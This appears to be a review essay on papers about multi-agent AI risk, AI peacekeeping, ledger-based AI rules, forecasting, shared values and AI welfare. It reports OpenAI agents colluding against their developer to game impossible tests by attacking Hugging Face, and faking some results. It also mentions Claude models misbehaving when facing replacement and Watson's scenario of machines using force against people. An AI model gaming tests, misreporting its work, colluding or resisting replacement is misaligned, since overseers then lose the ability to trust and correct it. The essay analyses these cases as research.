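| Collusion | Different | They cooperate where people want them to compete |

Manheim's coordination failures fall under miscoordination and conflict. His accidental steering and three adversarial kinds of failure mostly correspond to what Hammond and colleagues call risk factors, such as feedback loops and weak security. These risk factors can lead to any of the failures in the table.

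Manheim's list does not include collusion, but the 2025 report does, and one of its cases is pricing software at German gas stations. The two Amazon programs spoiled their own sellers' chances of a sale, which is a failure by Manheim's definition. When programs keep prices high together, the sellers gain at the customers' expense, so his definition does not count this as a failure. Researchers have since studied collusion as a separate subject, and *Colosseum* (2026) is about auditing for it in groups of AI agents that are supposed to cooperate.

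Hammond and colleagues also tested miscoordination. They trained one language model on American driving rules, which tell drivers to move right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, which tell them to move left. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while models without the special training failed in two. Each model had learned a workable rule, and the failures came from combining them. Because the researchers built in the mismatch, the result doesn't show how often such clashes would occur on real roads. They expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AIs get better at communicating, but greater abilities could make conflict and collusion worse.

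### Agents that cooperated against their developer

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a harder case for Manheim's definition, because the OpenAI agents involved cooperated against their developer's wishes. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, and many of them had tasks that were accidentally impossible. Together they looked for a way to get a passing score anyway. They divided up the work and developed conventions for claiming a job or vetoing a step. Some ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others.

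*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the scoring worked. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

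Manheim's definition covers only the harm that an agent does to its own outcome, whereas the main victims here were Hugging Face and OpenAI. The definition also doesn't specify whose goal counts. An agent that wrecked its own run at the urging of others fits the definition if its goal was to pass the test, but not if its goal had come to include the group's success. One could also say that the goal that matters is OpenAI's, which was to measure the agents' skills. In that case, every agent that cheated failed, and the help it got from others made the failure worse.

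Manheim acknowledged this gap, writing that his list excludes cases in which agents coordinate to manipulate a system and that larger groups might fail in ways he had not described. Collusion, as Hammond and colleagues use the word, is closer to what OpenAI's agents did, although they have competitive settings such as markets in mind and OpenAI's agents were supposed to work alone.

The incident does support Manheim's claim that agents act on incomplete models. The agents assumed that the scoring system would check how they had reached their answers, and they put much of their effort into defeating that check. METR understands that OpenAI never ran such a check. The agents were still harmful despite their mistake, because their search for information about the scoring led them to attack another company.

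### Keeping the peace among AIs

According to Greenblatt, most of the activity came from copies of a single internal model. This fits the view of Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher who expects similar machines to band together. His paper *Peacekeeping Conditions for an Artificial Intelligence Society* considers whether AI could end war between people. He sets three conditions: the AI system must run stably without human help, it must have a way to intervene in human conflicts on the basis of a common value, and all of humanity must be able to agree on that value. The paper examines only the first.

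In Yamakawa's thought experiment, people send a group of intelligent machines to make another planet habitable. The machines all share this goal and, by assumption, never lie to or betray one another. They spread out and act independently, so they can react quickly and no single accident can destroy them all. Each breaks the common goal into sub-goals that suit its surroundings. One machine might want a lake's water to grow plants, while another wants it to cool a power station. Each also tries to protect itself and acquire resources, because a broken machine can't help the mission.

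The machines could settle such disputes by sharing their goals, but Yamakawa sees three obstacles. Communication links fail or lag, machines of different designs understand the same goal differently, and checking every sub-goal against every other machine's takes a great deal of computing. Machines therefore team up with others that resemble them, because they can guess those machines' goals. The teams then compete for resources, which in the worst case threatens the whole society.

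His remedy is a "distributed goal management system". When two machines clash, a third judges how much each sub-goal contributes to the common goal, and both must accept its ruling. Machines also monitor one another for sub-goals that contradict the common goal, and in an emergency the system can suspend a machine's actions or shut it down. Tasks go only to machines that can understand them. If this works, every machine can trust that "all other agents intend socially acceptable goals".

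Yamakawa thinks machines could keep the peace among themselves more easily than people do. People cling to life and to the resources that sustain it because death is permanent, whereas a machine's software can restart from a backup. People also judge strangers' intentions partly by their appearance, but machines can communicate their goals directly.

Yamakawa did not build or simulate the system, and he acknowledges that many technical problems remain. For example, a judge must communicate with both sides, understand their goals and compute the consequences, so it faces the same three obstacles as the machines it judges. The assumption of honesty also rules out Manheim's adversarial failures. A machine that lied about its sub-goals could get past the monitors, and one that took control of a judge could use the rulings for its own ends.

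Peace among AI systems would not guarantee human safety either. OpenAI's agents also had rules for sharing work and stopping one another, and they used those rules to pursue a goal that no human had approved.

Who sets the common value therefore matters a great deal. In the thought experiment, people choose the mission before the machines leave. For Earth, Yamakawa suggests the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals as candidates. Governments agreed on these goals in 2015 but did not rank them. An AI judge would have to choose between economic growth and protecting the climate whenever the two conflicted, and whoever set the judge's priorities would hold much of the power.

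Yamakawa mentions that human operators could bend the rulings to their own wishes, but he does not say how to prevent it. He rejects majority voting among the machines because a program can be copied without limit. He describes no way for people to appeal against a ruling. The AIs would also persuade and educate people, so they could change the values they were supposed to serve. If nobody could overrule the system, it would be a singleton, meaning a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world, even though it consisted of many machines.

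### Rules on a shared ledger

Kristen Carlson, a researcher in a neurosurgery department affiliated with Harvard Medical School, relies less on judges and more on automatic enforcement. *Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* proposes twelve rules, which Carlson calls axioms. Most of them use a distributed ledger, or blockchain, which is a record that many computers hold in identical copies. The computers must agree before anyone can add an entry, and each block of entries is linked to the one before it, so changes to old entries can be detected.

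A smart contract is a program stored on such a ledger that carries out an agreement once its conditions are met. Nick Szabo, who came up with the idea before blockchains existed, used the example of a vending machine, which completes a sale without a shopkeeper. Smart contracts are central to the proposal because Carlson expects advanced AI to develop too fast for people to supervise. The rules fall into five groups by purpose:

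| Purpose | Rules |
|---|---|
| Control access | Licenses traded on a market; verified digital identities |
| Fix the AI's values | Ethics recorded openly; a ban on force and fraud; a control structure with these values at its root |
| Keep track of components | A unique code for each; a built-in module that checks its setup; a record of every use |
| Enforce the terms | Smart contracts; programs that run on many computers without a central owner; petitions to deny resources |
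| Encourage cooperation | Incentives designed with game theory |

Suppose a laboratory wants an algorithm that lets an AI rewrite its own code. The laboratory first proves its identity. A smart contract then checks whether it meets the license terms, which might include a record of safety tests and the consent of two-thirds of the researchers who have signed a set of safety principles. If it does, the laboratory receives the algorithm under a unique code. When the laboratory installs the algorithm, a built-in module checks the surrounding system and does not start if anything breaches a contract. The ledger records each use. If any party to the contract detects a violation, the module can shut the algorithm down, and other members can petition to deny the laboratory resources such as computing time.

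Later, AIs would license such components to their successors. Carlson imagines that perhaps 500 AIs in one generation would have to reach a consensus before the next generation got the technology. The default would be to stop, as in cell division, where a cell cannot enter the next stage until it passes certain checks.

Carlson describes the twelve rules as necessary and sufficient to keep AGI from harming humanity. Carlson found them by going through published lists of ways AI could become dangerous and looking for rules that would block each one, so the set can be complete only if those lists are. Carlson also tested whether each rule was needed by describing what would go wrong without it. Yet Carlson suggests that well-designed incentives, together with the ledger and a few other rules, might replace most of the set, in which case many of the rules are not necessary.

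The claim that the rules are sufficient does not hold up either. In the appendix, Carlson offers no guaranteed solution if AI takes over all human jobs. Carlson also concedes there that the rules alone do not seem to stop one AI from gaining overwhelming power, and adds the consensus between generations for that reason. Carlson acknowledges that an AI could still acquire ever more resources through voluntary trades under a ban on force and fraud. Carlson uses "ensuring" safety to mean making each danger as unlikely as possible, which is a more modest aim than the word suggests.

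Another weakness is that a ledger protects an entry only after someone has made it, so it preserves false entries too. In about 7% of the records of OpenAI's agents that METR examined, the agents had faked some of the results of their own actions, though only in small tests. A ledger filled from those records would have stored the faked results along with the real ones. Investigators could still use it to confirm that nobody had changed the records later.

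Smart contracts also carry out their authors' mistakes. In 2016 an attacker exploited an error in the code of The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, and took about a third of its money. Most of Ethereum's users then agreed to alter the ledger, which was supposed to be permanent, so that investors could get their money back. The repair took human judgment, and it showed that the ledger stays unchanged only as long as enough users want it to.

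The ledger also cannot control an AI outside the system. A developer could build one from unlicensed components on private computers, and no contract would run. Refusing to license an important algorithm might not keep it from such a developer for long. Carlson points out that Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, ten years apart, and that the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States. Because Carlson prefers market licenses to state control, the main pressure on a developer who refuses to join is a boycott. A developer who already has enough computers and money could ignore it.

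## Papers on forecasting, shared values and the welfare of AI

Any treaty or set of rules for AI depends on judgments about when dangerous systems might arrive, which values people want AI to have, and whether its own interests count. Four of the remaining five papers are about these questions, and the fifth is about school software.

### Forecasting transformative AI

In *A Holistic Framework for Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2019) argues that no single forecasting method suits AI. He calls AI transformative if it could dramatically reshape society, whether or not it matches human intelligence. Statistical forecasts need past data, and there is hardly any for a technology that nobody has built. The best trend available in 2019 was the computation used to train leading systems, which doubled every 3.5 months, but critics pointed out that this growth would soon become unaffordable.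 Prediction markets work best on simple, short-term questions. Even superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, do no better than chance on events more than five years away.

Surveys of experts are unreliable too. In one from 2016, the median answer was 45 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 120 years until they could do every job. AI Impacts, a research group that helped to run that survey, later repeated it, and between 2022 and 2023 the median date for the first milestone moved from 2060 to 2047. Gruetzemacher also objects to forecasts that give only a date, because planners need to know the route as well. He therefore proposes "judgmental distillation mapping", which works as follows:

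1. A forecasting team collects trends, data on patents and publications, existing forecasts, and scenarios from expert workshops.
2. The team questions experts over several rounds. An expert might look at a trend line, judge whether it can continue and suggest a better one.
3. From the answers, the team draws a map of roughly 6 to 30 technologies, with arrows for which ones contribute to others and how strongly.
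4. Experts or prediction markets forecast only the nearest technologies, and give a range of dates with probabilities.
5. A computer picks a date at random from each range, works out when the later technologies would follow, and repeats this many times. The results give a range of dates for each later technology.
6. Planners use the map to write scenarios and run role-playing exercises, and the team starts again with new data, perhaps every year.

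An example shows why the random draws help. Suppose a technology arrives one year after the later of two others. One of these will take two or six years and the other four or five, with equal chances. The four combinations put the new technology five, six, seven and seven years away, or 6.25 on average. Someone who used only the average dates of the first two would expect it in 5.5 years.

However, the simulation's results depend on the quality of the map. Experts supply the arrows, and Gruetzemacher distrusts their judgment of distant events. A breakthrough that nobody put on the map can't appear in the results. The team also has much influence, because it chooses the questions and decides how to merge the answers. The paper contains no real forecast, since its sample map uses random dates. Gruetzemacher suggested a trial with predictions that people could check after one to three years.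 In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2021), he and four co-authors, including Manheim, used rounds of expert questioning to set research priorities for the field, not to map paths to transformative AI.

Recent forecasters also combine methods, but usually more simply. METR measures the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and in 2025 it found that the length had doubled about every seven months. *AI 2027*, a scenario from the same year, combined trends with expert comments and war games. It follows one main path with two endings, whereas Gruetzemacher wanted a map of many paths.

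*Future-Ready Strategic Oversight of Multiple Artificial Superintelligence-Enabled Adaptive Learning Systems* (How, 2019) forecasts on a much smaller scale, predicting how pupils who use AI tutors will do in a mathematics test. Its data on 100 pupils in five schools are synthetic, so the paper demonstrates a statistical method but can't show whether any tutor works. Very little of the paper is about superintelligence, despite its title.

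### Agreement on values

In *Beneficial Artificial Intelligence Coordination by Means of a Value Sensitive Design Approach*, Umbrello (2019) looks for values that the people who make, use and regulate AI already share, as a basis for agreement among developers. Value sensitive design grew out of research on how people use computers. Its premise is that every technology favors some values over others, so designers should choose those values deliberately. They work out whom the technology affects, which values are at stake and how to settle conflicts between those values. They also interview and observe the people affected, and examine how the technology supports or obstructs their values.

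Designers then turn each value into norms, and those norms into requirements that engineers can implement. For example, transparency might lead to the norm that people can learn why a system made a decision, and then to the requirement that the system explain the logic and data it used. Designers can also work in reverse, starting from a requirement for varied training data and identifying diversity as the value behind it.

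Umbrello applied both directions to 223 written submissions and 57 oral testimonies that a House of Lords committee on AI gathered in 2017 and 2018 from academics, companies, non-profits and public bodies. Umbrello found 12 values in this evidence. Transparency had the most support, in 146 reports, followed by control with 141. Each is about half of the evidence if the count includes the testimonies and about two-thirds if it does not.

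The paper ranks data privacy third, but the table's row for it adds up to 33, which would put it ninth. The chart of the same data gives 127 for the third-ranked value. The chart's other eleven figures match the table's other rows, so 127 must be the figure for data privacy, and the table is probably wrong.

In the paper's published peer reviews, one reviewer asked whether the evidence represented the population in age, gender, occupation, education and family size. The final version states that it did not. Another reviewer asked how the method improved on conventional ones, but the final version doesn't test it against any other.

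Even a representative count of support for a value would be weak evidence that the groups could agree on a design, because it doesn't show what people would give up for that value. Chris Reed, a law professor who gave evidence, distinguished between systems whose decisions people can explain in advance and those they can understand only by testing them afterward. A company and a campaign group that both favor transparency might disagree about a law requiring advance explanations, because it could rule out some powerful systems. Transparency may also conflict with privacy if explaining a decision means revealing other people's data.

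Umbrello does report that those who made submissions accepted less innovation in return for transparency where fundamental human rights were at stake. This agreement is more useful for coordination than the ranking, but Umbrello doesn't say how many of them agreed, and people can still disagree about which uses of AI threaten those rights.

The paper leaves superintelligence aside to help with existing systems, and it does not examine how to build the values into them. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021), in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles*, later argued that value sensitive design must be changed for AI because people may not understand how a system learns, and a system that keeps learning may lose the values its designers gave it.

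### Machines with stricter morals than people

Watson (2019), in *The Supermoral Singularity*, worries about machines that take morality more seriously than people do. Suppose engineers give a machine the moral rules of a Western society. The machine notices that the rules are inconsistent and revises them, because it would consider rejecting a better morality evil. It feels obliged to share its conclusions, and other machines adopt them for the same reason. Shutting itself down would not stop the evil that people do, so it tries to make people change, by force if necessary. For example, a machine that regarded taxation as theft might think an armed uprising justified. Watson fears a war that humanity could lose.

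The weakest premise is that more consistent morals would lead machines to use force. A machine that believes both that violence is wrong and that it must stop evil by any means can resolve the contradiction by giving up either belief. Watson lists the initiation of violence among society's inconsistencies, so a machine that corrected that inconsistency would be less willing to start a war. Different machines might also revise the same rules in different ways and never form a common movement.

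Watson considers amoral machines less dangerous because, like sociopaths, they would tend to act alone. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this, because hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated in it without a shared moral cause.

### A science of AI welfare

*Towards AI Welfare Science and Policies* (Ziesche and Yampolskiy, 2018) considers how people should treat AI. AI welfare is the wellbeing of AI systems, if any can feel or have interests that matter morally. Ziesche and Yampolskiy argue that the chance of this is above zero, but don't try to prove that any can. They also argue that most minds may one day be digital, and that people were very late to recognize the wrongs of slavery and cruelty to animals. They add that an AI might take revenge for mistreatment, so protecting AI could also protect people.

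Many experts take the possibility of AI consciousness seriously. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* reports a survey of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, in which 67% of respondents said that machines definitely or probably could be conscious. In another survey, 39% of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that future AI systems would be conscious. These opinions about what is possible are not evidence that any existing system feels anything.

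One could ask an AI how it is faring, as doctors ask patients to rate their pain from 0 to 10. But patients sometimes give the answer they think others want, and babies and people with severe dementia can't answer reliably. An AI might likewise fake suffering if that helped it reach another goal. Language models add a difficulty that Ziesche and Yampolskiy do not discuss. These models learn from human writing, which contains many descriptions of pain, so they could complain convincingly without feeling anything.

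Ziesche and Yampolskiy therefore turn to animal welfare science, whose researchers observe how an animal's body functions and how it behaves, and work out which signs to use for each species. For AI, the equivalent of bodily signs would be measures such as running time and memory use. Ziesche and Yampolskiy know of no such measure that indicates suffering, but they suggest collecting the data now, because this takes few resources and researchers could search the records later. The search would be difficult, because researchers can't match a measure to suffering unless they have some other way of knowing which systems suffered.

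Observing behavior looks more promising. In a preference test, researchers let an animal choose between options and see what it seeks and avoids. An AI's choices usually serve its goal, so Ziesche and Yampolskiy propose offering it activities that either have nothing to do with the goal or serve it equally well. For example, if a program that sorts files can use either of two equally good procedures but keeps avoiding one, its goal does not explain why.

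The avoidance could still be a side effect of how engineers built the program. People infer that a limping animal feels pain partly because its nerves and evolutionary history resemble their own. AI has neither, so a preference test can show what a system tends to choose but not whether it feels anything. Researchers need a theory of which systems are conscious to infer feelings from choices, and the paper does not provide one.

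### Seven recommendations

Ziesche and Yampolskiy concentrate on two possible interests of digital minds, avoiding suffering and having a choice about their own deletion. They recommend that people:

1. research how to create only digital minds that neither suffer nor cause suffering;
2. research how to alter existing minds to the same end;
3. develop ways to measure suffering by observation;
4. develop ways to cure it;
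5. regulate the creation of minds that are bound to suffer;
6. not delete sentient minds against their interest;
7. delete sentient minds that wish it but can't do it themselves.

Recommendations 3 to 5 are fallbacks in case the earlier ones do not fully succeed. The fifth is complicated because some minds might accept suffering for a goal, as athletes do. Ziesche and Yampolskiy also note that a ban on creating such minds could resemble discrimination, a concern that also arises in debates about abortion and disability.

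The sixth has the largest consequences. Software can run indefinitely and is easy to copy, so anyone who made a million minds that wanted to survive would create a million permanent claims on computers and electricity. Ziesche and Yampolskiy concede that the rule could require a great deal of resources or even become impossible to keep, and hope that a future civilization will have far more energy. They also doubt that every digital mind would want to survive, since people may be projecting their own fear of death onto these minds.

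The paper distinguishes erasing a mind from switching it off while keeping its code and history. Storing a mind costs much less than running it, but would satisfy only minds that accept a pause with no guaranteed end. Storage would also help with a conflict that the paper overlooks. The rule as written would forbid deleting a dangerous AI that did not want to die, but people could still switch it off and store it.

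It is also unclear what counts as one mind. A single language model can hold thousands of conversations at once, and the end of a conversation could be anything from a death to an event of no moral importance.

### A superintelligence as enforcer

Ziesche and Yampolskiy doubt that people could enforce these policies. People may never fully understand what harms a digital mind, and some AIs that mistreat others may be too powerful for any human institution to control. They conclude that a friendly superintelligence, which could act as a singleton, would probably enforce the policies better, provided that its makers align it with the interests of all sentient digital minds as well as those of humans.

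The argument is sound if AIs become more powerful than every government, because human laws will not restrain them then. But it does not apply today, when people own the computers and decide what runs on them. An AI welfare law could bind developers and users, just as animal welfare law binds farmers and laboratories rather than animals.

The plan is also circular, because to align a superintelligence with the interests of digital minds, its makers would need some idea of what those interests are, and Ziesche and Yampolskiy say people may never fully know. The makers could leave the question to the superintelligence, but then nobody could check its answer. If it wrongly decided that trillions of simple programs could suffer, it might sacrifice human interests to theirs, and no one could overrule it. Yampolskiy now opposes building any superintelligence, which would rule out using one as the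 enforcer.

### AI welfare in practice

For years, AI companies did little of what the paper recommended. According to *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), a report whose lead authors include the philosopher Jeff Sebo, they had mostly treated AI welfare as imaginary or as a problem for the far future, and had made little or no effort to understand it or prepare policies.

Anthropic began to publish welfare assessments of its models in 2025. In its assessment of Claude Opus 4, released that May, Anthropic had the model choose between tasks and found that it tended to avoid harmful ones. This resembles Ziesche and Yampolskiy's preference test, but the choices may reflect only the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Eleos AI, an outside group, interviewed the model and found that its statements about its own experience changed with how the questions were framed. This supports the warning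 about self-reports, although being easily led is different from lying to reach a goal.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they chose in a virtual environment, where some choices carried costs or rewards. The two often matched, but more closely in some models than in others, and rewording a question could change the answers. Tagliabue and Dung were uncertain whether they had measured welfare.

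Anthropic has also acted on the possibility that its models have interests. In August 2025 it gave two Claude models the ability to end conversations with persistently abusive users. That November it promised to keep the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of every model it had publicly released for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. It made these promises partly for safety, because some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement. Ziesche and Yampolskiy had also expected better treatment of AI to make people safer.

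Keeping a model's weights corresponds to the 2018 paper's option of switching a mind off without erasing it. But Anthropic records a model's preferences without promising to follow them, so its policy is weaker than the sixth recommendation. Later writing on AI welfare cites the paper, but the similarities are not evidence that Anthropic drew on it. Anthropic's commitments are voluntary and do not bind its competitors.
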